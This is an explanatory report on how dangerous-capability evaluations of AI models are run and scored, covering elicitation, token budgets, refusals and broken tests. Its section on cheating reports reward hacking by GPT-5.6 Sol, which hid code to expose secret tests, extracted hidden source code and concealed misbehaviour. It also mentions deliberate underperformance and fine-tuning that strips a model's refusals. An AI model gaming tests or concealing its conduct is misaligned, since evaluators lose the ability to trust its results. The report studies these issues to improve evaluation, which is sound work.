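The unbiased estimate of pass@k uses the same counting method. The original formula by Dodge and colleagues allows the same configuration to appear twice in a pair, which gives 23.4% for two configurations. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased, and derived an unbiased one.

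The number of settings tried can change which method scores higher. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two methods of classifying film reviews. The simpler method had the higher expected score when the search covered fewer than ten settings, and the more complex one did better in longer searches. They also estimated that matching the published score of one question-answering system would take about 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics processor, a requirement the original paper had not mentioned. In a random sample of 50 conference papers from 2018, they found that only 10% gave the number of trials.

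A safety evaluator could use such a curve to show what attackers with different resources might achieve. If the curve is still rising at the end, more searching would probably turn up a higher score. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better configuration, because the winning score is partly luck. With the 20 equally good prompts, the curve would climb from 20% to 31% even though the search found no better prompt. Zhang and colleagues define a more useful target, the expected score on new tasks of the configuration selected by a search of a given size. For those 20 prompts, it stays at 20% however large the search.

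### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 50-point lead over a rival should win about 57% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Public records leave out unreleased models, so the researchers also collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Providers could test many variants and publish only the score of the one they released.

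The researchers could not see the private scores, so they do not know how much any company gained. They estimated the possible gain by simulation, in which the best of 20 different variants scored about 50 points above the average. They also submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

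LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They estimated that a provider testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, and expected this advantage to fade as new votes came in after release. They added that any provider could test several variants, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help providers find their best model.

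The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are fairly close. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 18 points, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact value is about 14. The larger gains in the simulation depend on differences between the variants. In one of the researchers' examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is 6.3 points, so luck would account for 9% of the winner's lead. The operators are right that such a gain is mostly real, at least as a measure of what Arena's visitors prefer.

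Their point about overlapping margins is weaker. The 17-point gap between identical models is well within the expected error, but a provider can exploit errors of that size by submitting a model twice and keeping the higher score. The response also doesn't address the missing results. Hiding the discarded variants' scores deprives the public of useful evidence about how well the companies are doing, as the software developer Simon Willison complained in response to the operators' first reply.

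Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a provider could test at once. Arena has adopted a different remedy. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still allows providers to test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a provider later releases one, its score remains "preliminary" until that variant has received enough new votes. Like held-out tasks, new votes reduce the luck in the winner's score, but they do not show how many variants lost.

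### Attackers who search

Attackers try many prompts and keep whatever works, so one could argue that safety evaluators should report the maximum score. OpenAI recommends that capability tests use the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use. Evaluators can follow that advice and still use held-out tasks, by searching for the strongest configuration and then reporting its score on new tasks instead of the score used to select it.

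If an attacker can try all 20 prompts on the same target and tell when one has worked, even the best run's 31% greatly understates the risk. The relevant figure in the example is 99%, the share of tasks that at least one prompt solves. To measure this risk, an evaluator should repeat the whole search on each held-out task and count the task as solved if any prompt succeeds.

The argument fails when the attacker cannot repeat the search or check the results. With only one try, or no way to tell which answer is right, the attacker succeeds just 20% of the time. The evaluator's search may also have relied on things an attacker lacks, such as practice targets that closely resemble the real one and a program that scores each attempt. OpenAI warns that giving attackers too large a budget in a safeguard test can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

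Reporting the highest score as a precaution adds a safety margin whose size depends on how many configurations the evaluator happened to try. Testing 100 equally good prompts instead of 5 raises the expected best score from 27% to 35% without making the model any more dangerous. An evaluator who wants a safety margin can instead set a lower threshold, or compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit of the held-out score.

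## When weak testing makes a model look safe

An evaluator can run a single test, report the result accurately, and still underestimate a model because the set-up limited its performance. This under-elicitation matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that its model is not dangerous.

According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Meta ruled out dangerous hacking ability in a model based on its own tests. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman does not think the model was dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests could not support it. Evidently, even a perfect score on that set did not show that the model was dangerous.

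The argument from a low score has four premises:

1. The tasks represent the danger, so a model that could help with a real attack would do well on them.
2. The model tried to succeed.
3. The set-up drew out the best performance the model can give.
4. Realistic attackers could do no better with the same model.

A developer who claims that a model lacks a capability must have tested it with the right tasks, effort and set-up. If the developer claims only that attackers could not get the capability out of the model, the set-up can be imperfect, as long as no realistic attacker has a better one.

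*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines what a test measures as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B). This is the expected success rate of model M when it follows procedure π on tasks drawn from D, with information I, environment E, harness H and budget B. Headlines usually mention only the model and its score. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

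### The tasks and the model's effort

In OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, mostly on harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack. They acknowledge that these tests match the danger only loosely, but argue that failure is still informative. They expect that a security professional could break into every simulated network in their test, so a model that can't probably lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack alone.

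A model that fails a test on its own may succeed with an attacker's help. OpenAI tested its models on five simulated networks, with and without a rough plan of attack (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The small model gpt-5-thinking-mini never broke into a simulated online retailer unaided, but with the plan it became the first model to break in. A skilled attacker could write such a plan, so the unaided failures do not show that the model would be useless to that attacker.

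The same tests raise doubts about whether the larger model, gpt-5-thinking, tried hard enough. The small model did better, and OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger one typically stopped sooner. On the one network that the small model solved unaided, it succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts and the larger model in none. That difference could easily be luck, but the gap was wider when both had the plan. If OpenAI is right, the larger model scored zero partly because it didn't persist, which a user might fix by telling it to keep going. A model can also score low because it refused or underperformed on purpose.

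### Prompts, tools and memory

Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. Stein-Perlman compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

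The prompt is usually the easiest thing to change. Evaluators can tell a model to plan ahead, split a task into parts or keep working. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) invited models to revise each answer or try a substantially different approach, and let them submit again. Even without feedback on whether an answer was right, the extra submissions raised success rates by 5 to 13 percentage points on five benchmarks. But the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so a user who cannot recognise the correct one would gain less.

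Tools help only if they suit the task. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser, which accounted for much of its improvement in biology but did little for hacking. Even after training with the browser, the model did not use it on 74% of the hacking challenges, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

A specialised harness can improve results more than a larger token budget. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system for finding security flaws in AI agents, in which one agent studies the target's code and another tries to exploit it. OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent Codex had a pass@1 of 38.4%. Quadrupling its token limit raised this to 45.8%, and matching AgentXploit's limit raised it to 46.3%. AgentXploit reached 59.3% on the same benchmark, so the token limit does not explain the remaining 13-point gap.

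Long tasks also need compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier work to fit the model's memory. McFadyen and colleagues' harness did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction on the company's simulated networks, and warns that testing without it would underestimate what some models can do. Without compaction, a model that runs out of room cannot use the rest of its token budget, so a larger budget would not help. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to test its models in Codex as a minimum, rather than only through a stripped-down interface.

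### Token budgets

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested how token budget affects models' performance on two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, so a 59% gain would mean about six more steps, and an attacker would need no particular technical skill to get it.

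The tokens are not very expensive either. In AISI's earlier study with Irregular, which used shorter tasks, an average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last, but almost anyone can afford the early ones.

Results in other subjects are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared the budgets evaluators typically use with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models.

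| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

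The small gains mean different things on different benchmarks. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold and the score barely moved, so extra tokens seem to help little there, at least in this harness. On TerminalBench, the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

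A token limit restricts models most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the tokens that models need for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Models need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

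### Parallel attempts

An evaluator can spend a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget works best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks where the model works step by step in a persistent environment. On The Last Ones, three attempts of 10 million tokens each would all be too short, but one attempt of 30 million might succeed.

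When each attempt is long enough, more attempts can reveal rare successes. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reported that the model failed all 16 attempts at one simulated network. When OpenAI retested it for the later GPT-5 system card, it succeeded once in 30 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 30 has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the first result was not strong evidence that ChatGPT agent couldn't succeed on that network.

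The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its score. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first gave its model a single attempt at the company's only test of AI research ability and published a score of about 0.15. The company later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

Counting rare successes can make sense even when an attacker has only one try. Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if a model succeeded in any of ten attempts, because it reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. On this view, a rare success is a sign that testers have not yet elicited the model's full ability.

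### Fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so prompting the released version tests only part of what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, assuming the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

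First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a browser and to answer specialised questions, including some about errors that OpenAI had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges from high-school, college and uncategorised sets. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a separate set of professional challenges for the final score.

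Training substantially improved the model's biology results. The released model had scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The trained version beat the human experts' baseline on those questions. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, and worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the internal biology tests.

Training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. Its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it never broke into a simulated network without hints. The original model had not been refusing the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The researchers also tried training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting it choose the best of several next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points.

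This is much better evidence than a single low score, because the researchers tried several ways to raise it. But their harness was basic, as they acknowledge, which weakens the evidence. Many of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches. A better harness might prevent some of these failures even if more training does not.

### The version tested and the version sold

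Sometimes the public can buy a stronger configuration than the one tested for the system card. OpenAI sold GPT-5 with a "pro" mode, which uses extra computing power to run several lines of reasoning in parallel. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the ordinary reasoning model's safety results "strong proxies" for pro mode and did not repeat those tests, except in biology. It tested pro mode there because parallel reasoning can raise scores and the ordinary model was already close to the threshold for a High rating. OpenAI applied that rating to both modes as a precaution.

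The practice attracted attention in 2026, partly by accident. Mahajan and a colleague meant to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro. The run cost them $6,000 and produced noticeably higher scores. They looked for OpenAI's safety results for Pro and found none. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, it published the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) but no card for GPT-5.4 Pro. Mahajan and the colleague objected in *the current sota model was released without safety evals* (2026).

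A commenter replied that Pro was probably the same model with software that compares several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The commenter argued that if OpenAI had shown the model was safe even in an attacker's harness, it would also be safe in OpenAI's own. The pair corrected their post to say that Pro was probably not a separate model and that others had raised the issue before. They still called for independent tests, because outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI should have made another exception like the one it made for GPT-5 in biology.

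The commenter's argument works only if OpenAI tested the ordinary model with elicitation at least as strong as Pro's. Any attacker with a subscription can use Pro, so a claim that the model falls below a threshold must account for Pro. Whether OpenAI tested the model that strongly matters less if the model already has the rating in question. GPT-5.4 Thinking came with safeguards for High cyber capability, and Mahajan and the colleague thought catastrophic misuse highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's safeguards. A stronger mode could still matter for a Critical rating.

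In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI again treated the ordinary model's results as proxies for Pro's, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the mode could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. Outsiders can run a rough check by asking the ordinary model the same question many times, having a model pick the best answer, and seeing how much the score rises.

Safety tests can also use higher settings than customers have. For example, OpenAI ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity setting than customers could select at the time.

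### When to stop

Evaluators can always try another prompt or buy more tokens, so they need a rule for when to stop. One option is to continue until the score levels off. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra computing power still lets a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth at the budget limit as follows, where y is the score in percentage points:

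growth = (y(limit) − y(half the limit)) / log₁₀(2)

Growth is classed as weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means a rise of less than about 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, two late successes are enough to exceed this threshold, and all ten models exceeded it at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of five attempts is enough, and three of five models were still improving by this measure at 100 million tokens. The measure is therefore good for detecting small gains, but it cannot show that they will continue.

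Using more tokens eventually brings diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, finds that extra tokens can make up for less training only within certain limits. But a score can also level off because of a time limit, a cap on turns or poor memory management. It can also stay at zero for a long time before it rises. On The Last Ones, for example, the number of complete attacks stayed at zero below 30 million tokens. A plateau shows that more of the same elicitation would not help, but a different harness still might.

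Evaluators can also match the resources of a named attacker. AISI suggests considering the attacker's skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. This ties the test to the claim developers usually want to make, but evaluators have to guess what attackers have, and the guess goes out of date as tokens get cheaper and better harnesses become public. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall when attackers gain better resources. Developers may also skip the comparison with attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% on this point because the company listed suitable elicitation methods without connecting them to what attackers would do.

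The simplest rule is a fixed budget, which lets evaluators compare models on equal terms. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to track progress in hacking, but acknowledged that this understated what models could do. The gap grows as models improve. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

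Fixed limits can also distort comparisons between AI agents and people. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce machine-learning research. Human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent, but joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that they had four times as long. The agents' time limit may have been reasonable in early 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours.

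AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget per attempt at which a success costs least on average. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of $5 attempts, 20% of $10 attempts and 25% of $20 attempts. A success then costs an average of $100, $50 and $80, so the evaluator would choose the $10 budget. An attacker who can keep trying would also do best with $10 attempts, but one with only a single chance would spend $20 to get the 25% success rate.

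Evaluators should not confuse any of these rules with stopping once the score is precise. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops testing at that point, and in trials it used 57% to 97% fewer attempts than planned. The tool requires more data when successes are very rare, but it cannot show whether a better harness would have raised the score.

For a claim that a model is not dangerous, the most relevant rule is to test the model with the resources an attacker would have, provided the evaluator states the assumed resources and also tests well beyond them. Noam Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes plotting performance against computing power and revising developers' risk frameworks to allow for realistic heavy use. A reader who thinks attackers will have ten times the assumed computing power can then look up the result on the curve instead of arguing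 about whether the evaluator stopped too soon.

### Testing beyond an attacker's means

Elicitation can also overstate the risk. OpenAI's threshold for a High rating in biology is about helping novices, but Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but probably not while hiding on a live network.

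Feedback can also give a model an unrealistic advantage. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points without it. Such feedback is realistic only when the user can check each answer.

If a model fails even with more help than any attacker could provide, that is good evidence that attackers would fail too. If it succeeds, the result may only show what the model can do for its developer, so the evaluator should remove the unrealistic help and test again before treating the success as evidence of danger.

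## Refusals, cheating and broken tests

Even with a good set-up, some attempts end in neither a genuine success nor a genuine failure. The model may refuse the task or get the answer through a shortcut, or its server may fail partway through. The evaluator then has to count the attempt as a success or a failure, or leave it out. If there are many such attempts, this choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

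### What to do with a refusal

In a safeguard test, a refusal is the result the developer hopes for. In a capability test it is closer to a missing answer.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the laboratory know-how that people usually learn only through practice or from colleagues. Astra's published scores correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals, which include replies that avoided part of the question. The threshold was 80%, based on experts' consensus answers.

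| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| Leave out | 38 of 44 | 86% |
| Count as successes | 54 of 60 | 90% |

Astra needed to get 10 of the 16 missing answers right to reach the threshold. Guessing among the four choices would have given it about 4 correct answers, and matching its accuracy on the other questions would have given it about 14. It was probably capable of passing, unless it mainly refused questions it would have got wrong.

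OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached the High level in biology. One is the set of tacit-knowledge questions. The other three cover problems in virology experiments, errors planted in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA), and errors in unpublished procedures that scientists have used (TroubleshootingBench). On these three, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. OpenAI published one set of scores that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes. The scores with refusals left out can be calculated from these two, assuming the first gave refusals no credit.

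| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Astra passed two thresholds on raw scores and three on adjusted scores. Only the tacit-knowledge result depends on how refusals are counted. Astra passed the virology test and TroubleshootingBench even with every refusal counted against it, and it would have failed ProtocolQA even if it had answered every refused question correctly.

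OpenAI cited the three passes when it decided, as a precaution, to treat Astra as High. Its thresholds are only indicative, so two passes might have led to the same rating. OpenAI also suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are now too easy to be informative, and may retire both. That would leave one pass and one failure, neither of which depends on how OpenAI treats refusals.

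Counting refusals as successes makes sense when a developer wants to rule out a dangerous capability, because it gives the highest score the missing answers could have produced. It works badly for tracking progress. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so training a model to refuse more makes it look more capable. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to that training. Counting refusals as failures can make a model look less capable than it is, as happened when gpt-oss initially scored zero on questions about biological threats.

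SecureBio leaves refusals out and reports the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly. On its virology test, Astra scored 57.8% by this method. Models do not refuse at random, though, and if a model refuses the most dangerous questions, its score covers only the milder ones.

Leaving refusals out also makes models harder to compare. On another SecureBio test, WCB, Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 67.6%. If the two models refused different questions, SecureBio scored them on different sets of questions, which may explain some of the gap. Comparing them only on questions that both answered would remove this problem, but the result would still leave out the questions that either model refused.

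A helpful-only model answers questions that the ordinary model refuses, so it is usually the best option when one is available. OpenAI reports helpful-only scores on several of its tests for the Critical level in biology. The helpful-only version of Astra did slightly better than the ordinary version at predicting which animals' cells a coronavirus can enter (0.45 against 0.42, with a threshold of 0.75), but slightly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein (0.35 against 0.40, with a threshold of 0.60).

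These differences may be noise, but the extra training that removes refusals can also change a model's abilities. OpenAI put the higher of the two versions' protein scores in its table, which is a cautious choice when both scores are well below the threshold.

### When the model cheats

OpenAI defines reward hacking, which evaluators also call cheating, as getting a high score through a shortcut or other behaviour that the evaluator did not intend. It raises scores, just as refusals lower them, and has had a large effect on METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress.

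METR times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little background on the project could finish in two hours.

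METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and once METR disallowed those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. According to METR's June report (METR, 2026), Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

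| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The first rule assumes that Sol could not have done any of these tasks honestly, and the last assumes that it could have done them all. Excluding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

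Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates extend METR's curve far beyond anything it tested. Each confidence interval accounts for chance under a single rule, but not for the possibility that the rule is wrong.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on scores from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

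Closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks is better than any counting rule. The current version of ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, keeps the model offline and stops it from installing new software, partly to prevent reward hacking. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the prompt and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. An evaluator comparing several models needs to run all of them on the repaired version.

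### Whether a cheat is evidence of danger

A real attacker does not care whether a model breaks in the way the test designer intended. Extracting hidden source code from a test system takes some of the same skills as extracting it from a company. On this view, an evaluator who scores such an attempt as zero discards evidence of danger.

OpenAI tested Astra on software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. While building attacks on the assigned flaws, Astra found and used two previously unreported ones. If only attacks on the assigned flaw earned credit, such an attempt could count as a failure, even though an attack that uses an unknown flaw is usually harder to defend against.

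However, cheating shows only that a model has the skills the cheat required. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model has to identify which of five designed proteins will bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that exactly one would, but some snapshots worked this out from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". A model that knew this could get 20% of the questions right by guessing, against a threshold of 30%, without knowing any biology. Astra itself scored zero. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because of this leak.

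An attempt can also support one claim but not another. ExploitBench tests models on past flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to run its own code on the target. ExploitBench gives full credit for this, but ExploitGym would give none because an AI judge has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

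Astra succeeded if the test is whether it can attack a target running old software, but failed if the test is whether it can turn a newly announced flaw into an attack. The 2024 flaw it recalled would not work against an up-to-date browser. OpenAI warns that recalling known flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

Evaluators can avoid choosing between these views by recording a cheat twice. The main score should cover the skill the test was built to measure, and a separate entry should describe what the model did and how hard that was to do. The separate entry is also useful evidence about the model's conduct. METR listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among Sol's undesirable tendencies, but was somewhat reassured that these tendencies were overt enough for people to notice.

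### Broken tasks and interrupted attempts

A model can also fail because the test is broken. OpenAI's playbook lists wrong answer keys, missing files and unreliable services among the common causes, and the company stopped using one test of AI research after finding that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. An evaluator should discard impossible tasks, but has to check for cheating just as carefully.

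Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, each at a different task, and appears to succeed in 40. Eight of the successes are cheats, and 15 of the failures are on impossible tasks. An evaluator who inspects only the successes counts the cheats as failures and reports 32%. One who inspects only the failures discards the 15 impossible tasks and reports 40 of 85, or 47%. Inspecting both gives 32 of 85, or 38%. Each correction is justified, but making only one biases the result, and an evaluator with a preferred answer can choose which one to make.

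It is harder to decide whether interrupted attempts should count. AISI wrote that both Astra models solved Zero Energy "in every completed run". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

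GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 92% if the interrupted attempt counts as a failure and 100% if it is excluded. The choice hardly matters with so few attempts, because even 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

If there were more interruptions, excluding the interrupted attempts could matter a great deal, even if the interruptions had nothing to do with the model. Attempts that are going badly tend to last longer, so outages are more likely to interrupt them. Suppose a model succeeds half the time. Its successes take 15 hours, its failures use up the full 100 hours allowed, and every hour there is a 1% chance of an outage that ends the attempt. About 86% of the attempts that would have succeeded will finish, but only 37% of those that would have failed. The success rate among completed attempts will be 70% instead of 50%.

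Resuming an interrupted attempt from a saved copy removes the bias. Replacing it with a fresh attempt leaves the result at 70%, because the replacements face the same outages. If resuming is impossible, the evaluator can at least report how many attempts started and give the score with the interrupted ones counted first as successes and then as failures. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful attempt on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so outages are a realistic concern for the longest tests.

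### When the target is easier than intended

Some faults affect the whole test. On Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models access to internal resources beyond AISI's intended boundary, although EconoTimes reports that they did not obtain any login credentials this way. If every attempt had this advantage, excluding some attempts cannot correct for it. The 23 successes in 23 completed attempts do not make the error less important either, because repeating a test reduces the effect of luck but not of a shared fault.

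The result matters mainly as evidence about well-defended targets. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review. The error left the network less well defended than AISI meant it to be, which weakens that evidence even if the error also made the test more realistic, since real companies misconfigure their networks too.

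AISI still considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems reasonable, because the models had to do a great deal of further work to take over the network. But the test cannot show how often they would have succeeded from the intended starting point, and finding that out would require new attempts on a corrected network.

OpenAI did make a further attempt after a similar problem. Its own experts tested whether Astra could find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combine them into a working attack. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

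Only the second success should count as a success against the real browser. It is enough to show that Astra can break in, but it is much weaker evidence of how long an attack takes or how often one works. Astra began the second stage with an attack that already worked on an easier target, so neither 12 hours nor the 41-hour total is a good estimate of the time it would need starting with the official release.

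When a target is easier than intended, a success is weaker evidence that a model is capable, but a failure is more reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which is more reassuring if it had the same extra access as the Astra models. Faults can also make a target harder, so evaluators should check the set-up after a failure as carefully as after a success. Such faults can also create risks outside the test. OpenAI reports that an error by Irregular gave models access to the public internet during hacking exercises that were supposed to be isolated from it.

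### Rules for leaving attempts out

Before testing begins, the evaluator should write down the permitted reasons for excluding an attempt. Each reason should describe something that happened during the attempt, such as the target server being unreachable for more than ten minutes, and should not refer to the score. Every attempt that started stays in the total unless one of these reasons applies. This default resembles intention-to-treat analysis in medical trials.

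Even with written reasons, reviewers may disagree about whether a clever solution is a cheat or a vague answer is a refusal. Such judgments roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. Reviewers should not know how their decisions will affect the total. A reviewer who knows that disallowing one more success would bring a model below a threshold may look harder for a reason to do so.

One way to prevent this is to give the reviewer records of successful and failed attempts in random order, without the model's name, the running total or the threshold. The reviewer can often tell whether a particular attempt succeeded, but not how many others did. A second reviewer can check a sample to see how often the two agree. AI judges, which OpenAI uses to detect cheating in some of its tests, can apply the same instructions to every attempt without seeing the total. But they make mistakes, so people need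 to check a sample of their decisions.

OpenAI's playbook recommends telling readers which apparent successes the evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. The same information is just as useful for refusals and failures. A report should give how many attempts started, finished, ended in refusal, involved cheating or hit a technical fault, followed by the score under each reasonable rule for counting them. OpenAI already does most of this for refusals by reporting two scores for each biology test.

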